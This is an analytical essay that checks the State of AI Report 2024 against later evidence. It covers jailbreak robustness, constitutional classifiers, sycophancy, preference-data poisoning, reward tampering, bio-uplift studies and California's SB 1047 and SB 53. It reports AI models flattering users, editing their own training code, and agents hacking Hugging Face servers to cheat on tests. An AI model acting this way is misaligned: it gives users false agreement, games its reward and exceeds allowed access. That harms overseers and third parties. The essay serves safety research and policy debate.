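The later data are more encouraging. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it tested. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. For another, released six months later, it took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. Both models would count as failures by slide 8's standard, but the second took an expert about 40 times as long to break, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Protection was much weaker outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

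The defences that AISI credits include Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and uses a language model to generate training examples from it. The output classifier scores an answer as the main model generates it and can cut it off midway. Input and output filters turned out to be very useful, although Zou and colleagues had dismissed them as cumbersome and often vulnerable.

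Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get it to answer ten dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and nobody had got more than six with detail similar to that model's.

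The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a second version that needed less computing. In automated tests, this version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. Refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. Combining the best figures from the two systems would be a mistake, because the people who spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype never attacked the second version in this study, and an automated test is usually easier to pass than a contest with prize money. Even so, the claim that every fix had failed became hard to defend within about four months of the 2024 edition.

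FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, made a broader comparison in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, including biology and cybersecurity.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
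|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI left more powerful kinds of attack for a later version, and its prices apply to someone using its own tools. It had also helped Anthropic beforehand. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 work, thanks FAR.AI and the British and American institutes for red teaming Anthropic's system. That calls for some caution about Claude's ranking, though OpenAI's model did equally well against the same attacks.

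Fable 5 shows why the two meanings of "failed" matter. Amazon researchers reportedly got around its safeguards before the June export directive. Anthropic then tightened them, and FAR.AI's attacks in mid-July found no universal jailbreak. Despite the earlier bypass, the model was far harder to break than Grok 4.5.

For society as a whole, though, the model that is easiest to break may matter most. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead, if Grok is capable enough to help. Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because their users can easily remove refusals and switch off any separate filter. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds that a developer can't patch copies already downloaded. The sentence on slide 8 is closest to the truth for open-weight models.

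### Training that rewards the wrong thing

Later in the safety section, Benaich and Chalmers cover problems that, unlike jailbreaks, can arise without an attacker, because the score developers use in training only approximates what they want.

Slide 188 concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Anthropic's researchers found that leading AI assistants consistently flattered users by giving biased feedback, going along with their beliefs and giving way to false claims. Human raters tend to prefer supportive answers, so a model can learn to agree with people who are wrong even if nobody intends it to.

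RLHF usually trains a separate reward model to predict raters' preferences and score the main model's answers. The main model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the subject of slide 189, removes the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers had already used it for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. If exploiting a flawed reward model were the only cause of the problem, DPO should have solved it.

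Researchers found that direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also lead to over-optimisation, in which a model keeps improving on the training measure while its answers get worse by the standard people care about. The effect grows as developers let the model move further from its starting point. Benaich and Chalmers suggest that the training objective may leave too much undetermined, so the model can come to favour answers unlike any in its data. Larger models and careful tuning help somewhat. Benaich and Chalmers also report, on slide 185, that tampering with under 5% of the preference data was enough to manipulate a model.

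Slide 196 covers reward tampering, a more extreme possibility in which the model alters its training process to score higher. Anthropic's researchers built a series of training environments that gave models chances to cheat, starting with political flattery and ending with serious deception. Models that had learned the milder kinds of cheating went on to worse kinds without being specifically trained to, and some edited their own code when the researchers made it available. The most severe behaviour occurred in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, even though the researchers had done their best to encourage it.

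That rate is low for a single conversation, but it is less reassuring in training, where a model makes an enormous number of attempts. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a rare trick that works may become common. Benaich and Chalmers warned against underestimating how readily models look for shortcuts.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how much damage AI agents can do by taking shortcuts. OpenAI was testing agents on 898 difficult cybersecurity tasks, some of which might have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. The agents rarely gave up, and their attempts to cheat by looking for solutions online were a main cause of the incident. OpenAI found that a training run for the model chiefly responsible had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have made this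 behaviour more likely. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data, but none of this improved their scores.

These agents don't provide a new rate to compare with 45 in 32,768, since the models, tasks and incentives were all different. They were looking for answers to a test, which is more ordinary than reward tampering, but it became a serious security breach because they were good at hacking. In 2024 the natural worry was that models would progress from mild cheating to tampering with their own training. By 2026 a capable model could be dangerous when it was only trying to cheat on a test.

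The incident also weakens Air Street's view that much safety research wasn't alarming, because it happened during a company's own routine testing. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But developers train and test models before customers get them, often without those protections.

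### Looking inside the model

On slides 197 and 198, Benaich and Chalmers cover sparse autoencoders, the most prominent tool in 2024 for finding out what a model is computing. Knowing this would help if a good score can hide bad behaviour. Researchers generally thought that a single neuron in a language model mixed unrelated concepts, so reading neurons one by one would be hopeless. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that re-expresses the model's activity as a combination of "features", with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

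Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning it up changed the model's output, which is better evidence than a correlation between the feature and the topic. OpenAI then trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. For each input, the autoencoder kept only the k strongest features and set the rest to zero. Only 7% of its features never became active, compared with up to 90% for earlier methods on large models.

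The case for sparse autoencoders depends on the assumption that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. If they rarely did, researchers could often study the model's own neurons instead of training a second network that reproduces their activity imperfectly. The Golden Gate experiment would still be valid, but sparse autoencoders would become one tool among several, and the title of slide 197, "Anthropic breaks open the black box", would seem premature.

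Better tools for interpreting models' internals also help attackers. Slide 200 covers work in which researchers found how a model distinguishes harmful from harmless instructions, then used that finding to make it comply with harmful ones.

### Biological risk and everyday misuse

The answers that safeguards are meant to block matter only if they help someone do harm. Benaich and Chalmers write on slide 201 that an unpublished Anthropic study in 2023 had raised concern about biological risks, and that other organisations had struggled to replicate it. OpenAI compared people using GPT-4 and the internet with people using the internet alone on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised experts' scores by 0.82 and students' by 0.41. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that the language models of the time did not meaningfully change the operational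 risk of a biological attack.

The word "uncertain" in the slide's title was a fair summary. OpenAI's study found a small uplift, and a smaller one for students, who would be the greatest concern if AI were replacing expertise. But both studies tested the models of their time, and a null result for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next.

Later evidence gives more reason for concern. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. AISI also reports that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who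 used it more were more likely to succeed. Eager or able participants may have used the model more, so the link between use and success is weaker evidence that the model caused the success.

Turning a feasible protocol into a weapon would still take materials, equipment and enough skill to carry out many steps without being caught. AISI's results cover models released up to October 2025, and they don't directly contradict RAND, which asked about the risk of an actual attack. But they make it much harder to argue in 2026 that a chatbot is no more help than a search engine. Biology is also among the areas where companies have improved their safeguards most. Even Grok 4.5, the weakest model in FAR.AI's comparison, had no universal jailbreak for biology, whereas its predecessor Grok 4.3 had ten.

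Safeguards on chatbots don't cover specialised tools for designing proteins or modifying genes, some of which are open source. Benaich and Chalmers report on slide 202 that researchers worry these tools could help someone create a pathogen or evade the screening of DNA orders. The proposed remedies include checking customers' identities and controlling access to the tools, and neither depends on a model refusing requests.

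On slide 203, Benaich and Chalmers ask whether people were worrying about the wrong harms. Google DeepMind had found that most misuse of generative AI involved easily accessible features and little technical skill. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate its chief financial officer. In South Korea, people shared fake pornography of female students on Telegram. Better jailbreak defences would have helped little if the tools could already make these images without a jailbreak. Benaich and Chalmers reasonably conclude that such cases call for policy more than technical fixes.

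But counting cases gives more weight to common harms than to rare, severe ones. There will be more fraud than biological attacks in any year, but one successful attack could kill more people than all the fraud. The two kinds of misuse are also less separate than they were. Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone actors using AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and of states using them for cyberattacks. Some of the successful jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

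## SB 1047: the report's reading of the veto and the laws that followed

In 2024, no American statute required companies to put safeguards on their most capable models or test them for dangerous abilities. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required both. Benaich and Chalmers discuss the bill on slide 155, in the politics section rather than the safety section.

The State of AI Report 2024 says the first draft of SB 1047 "spooked industry". The draft had an unconventional way of deciding which models it covered, new rules on reporting, compliance and enforcement, and a government body to oversee frontier models. Technology companies, venture capitalists and prominent state Democrats pushed back, and amendments removed these "controversial provisions". Anthropic and Elon Musk supported the amended version, OpenAI, Meta and a trade group still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed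 it. The bill that reached Newsom was much stronger than the report's account suggests, with more left in it for opponents to dislike.

### The bill that reached the governor

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. From 2027, a state agency would reset the number of operations every year but could not change the $100 million threshold, which would rise only with inflation.

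The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale by a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight, and other comparably grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

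Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer then had to follow the protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted version. Before release, the developer had to run the tests and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This was the bill's strongest duty because it could block a release, but the developer judged the risk itself and needed nobody's permission to go ahead.

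From 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to get an independent audit and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity and purpose of any customer using enough capacity to train a covered model. This rule applied to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that minimum speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

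If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, those limits are $10 million and $30 million. The state could also seek damages and court orders. The bill also protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who assessed these risks from retaliation for reporting concerns to the state, even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

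### What the amendments removed

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* traces part of its origin to a woman who explained AI risk to a state senator. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Overriding him would have taken two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there.

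The most important amendments came in mid-August. Calvin lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator, from the bill and gave its main tasks to an existing state agency. He also dropped the threat of perjury charges and limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent danger. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of providing "reasonable assurance".

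Benaich and Chalmers are therefore right about some of the enforcement and about the Division. But the bill kept a second body, the Board of Frontier Models, which grew from five members to nine and had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance. The bill also kept the reporting and compliance duties and made a few of them stricter. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, which the earlier draft had them send to the Division, and the state's rules for auditors became binding.

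The bill did drop its unconventional scope test, which had covered any model that could reasonably match the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Calvin doesn't mention this among the August changes, so an earlier amendment probably removed the test.

"Supported" also overstates Anthropic's position. In its letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) set out the bill's pros and cons but did not ask him to sign it. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and immediately added "we are not certain of this". It judged the amended text to be about halfway between the original and what it had asked for. It liked the bill mainly because companies would have to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, whereas at the time nothing stopped them from making misleading statements. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before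 any harm had occurred.

### Why Newsom refused

Benaich and Chalmers sum up Newsom's reasons with two short quotations from his veto message, about "a false sense of security" and "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits everyone. Together, they sound like an argument against regulation, but Newsom (2024) also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He attributed the false sense of security to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings.

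Newsom's criticism of the size test had some merit, because a dangerous model that cost $20 million would have escaped most of the bill. The agency could lower the threshold for computing operations, but the $100 million floor was fixed. However, somebody has to measure a model's "actual risks" before a law can depend on them, and the size test determined who had to do it. Without that test, the bill would also have burdened the start-ups and researchers whom many opponents said they were defending.

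Some supporters did not believe Newsom. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed these comments while there was still time to change the bill.

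The bill's supporters mostly blamed the veto on money. Transformer ran the headline *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". The industry lobbied hard, but so did the bill's supporters, who included actors, unions and well-known AI scientists. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in a computing journal, quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "had created its own weather system". Heavy lobbying before a veto is weak evidence that lobbying caused it, since Newsom may have found some of the opponents' arguments convincing.

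Those arguments varied. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, as ThePrint reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and a duplication of federal work. *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions*, an issue of the newsletter The Batch, carried the popular argument that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter of 19 August that welcomed the amendments but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's construction. Wiener could not have satisfied OpenAI or the Chamber by redrafting, because they objected to California legislating on this at all, or at least so early.

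Anthropic's explanation comes closest to the one on slide 155. Anthropic thought the bill attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents had "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens until very late. This view deserves some weight because the company mildly favoured the result. The Senate votes also fit this explanation, since opposition grew from one senator to nine while the enforcement provisions became milder. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment commentary published two days before the State of AI Report, likewise advised supporters of regulation to design their next attempt around what had gone wrong.

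### Air Street's campaign against the first draft

Benaich and Chalmers had taken a side in this fight. Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster* refers to the bill itself, not the later veto. The essay dates from June 2024, when the state was still preparing to pass the bill, and discusses a version that predated the August amendments. Benaich's podcast feed, also called *Air Street Press*, lists the essay just above that month's newsletter.

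Air Street's best criticism was that the scope test confused performance with computing power, so one badly trained model could set a low bar that brought much smaller models into scope. The final text did not repeat this drafting mistake. Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2024), the June newsletter, also objected that developers would need a remote kill switch for every copy of a model, which is impossible once strangers have downloaded it. The final text required a shutdown only of copies the developer controlled.

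The worry about open-source models did not go away entirely. Developers still had to consider what might happen after someone removed a model's safeguards, so a company with a truly dangerous model might have been unable to publish its weights. Air Street saw this as a threat to research, but developers can't fix an open-weight model after release, which is a good reason to make them consider misuse beforehand.

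Air Street criticized some of its own side's arguments against the bill. It called "regulatory capture" a losing argument, because large technology companies had not lobbied for this bill. It found the argument for regulating only applications snappy but weak, since governments already regulate some technologies directly, including radio frequencies, engines and encryption standards. It told opponents to stop arguing on X and instead collect examples from founders and propose alternatives, because legislators would never agree to do "literally nothing".

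Anthropic is a counterexample to Air Street's later suggestion that the bill made companies rethink their talk of extinction. In its letter about the bill, Anthropic warned of serious misuse of AI in "as little as 1-3 years". Companies that opposed the bill may well have become more careful about what they said, but Air Street cites no statement in which one of them links that caution to the bill.

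### The executive order and the election

California acted partly because the federal government had done so little. On slide 154, Benaich and Chalmers describe Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies, such as to develop cybersecurity standards and study the labour market. Its main requirement for companies was to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 1047 also used, and to share safety test results.

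Benaich and Chalmers write that the White House had decided to make the companies' voluntary commitments "binding". That goes too far, because the executive order required companies to report test results but not to pass the tests. They were right that the order was fragile. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement.

Slide 180 is titled "Safety goes partisan (sort of)", and the qualification was wise. Republicans accused Biden's order in their platform of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and JD Vance, Trump's running mate, had accused large technology companies of using AI safety to capture their regulators. But many people had interpreted Kamala Harris's remarks around the Bletchley summit as a criticism of the focus on safety at the expense of ethics. Benaich and Chalmers concluded that safety remained bipartisan in Congress,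 citing an AI policy roadmap from May 2024. Four senators, two from each party, wrote that roadmap, so it is weak evidence of what the other 531 members thought. On slide 155, Benaich and Chalmers saw "little prospect of bipartisan consensus" on broader federal regulation.

SB 1047 doesn't fit a party split either. A Democratic governor vetoed a Democratic senator's bill after Democrats in Congress had criticised it.

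### What California passed instead

Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that followed their recommendations. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* calls the bill's rules the country's first transparency requirements for the safety plans of the most advanced models. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

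| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
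| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None, though large developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on managing the most serious risks |
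| Cloud companies | Must check large customers | No duties |
| State oversight | Board of Frontier Models approves rules | Emergency services office receives reports |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's transparency requirements but dropped most of its power to make companies do things they didn't want to do. It also set much lower penalties for expensive models. After a $1 billion training run, a first violation could have cost a company up to $100 million under SB 1047, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53.

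SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer can count without either. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, so a company might not have to report a similar breach. SB 1047's test was whether an event had demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which is better if the point is to learn from near misses.

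SB 53 also casts doubt on the reason Newsom gave for his veto. It has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue test exempts small developers from most duties, however dangerous their models. If the focus on size had been his decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The simplest explanation is that he objected more to what SB 1047 required than to which developers it covered, though he may have thought a size test more tolerable in a law about disclosure, or the experts may have persuaded him.

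### New York, Washington and Congress

New York also moved from a proposed ban on releasing dangerous models to a transparency law, but more quickly. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which, like SB 1047, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its financial regulator.

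Meanwhile, the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, with nearly every Republican senator voting for removal. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some states' broadband funding at risk and called for a federal law to override state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 would remain in force unless a court blocked it or Congress overrode it.

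A year later, the main proposals in Congress took the opposite approach. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which even the first draft of SB 1047 did not require. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, much as the companies' employees had suggested that summer.
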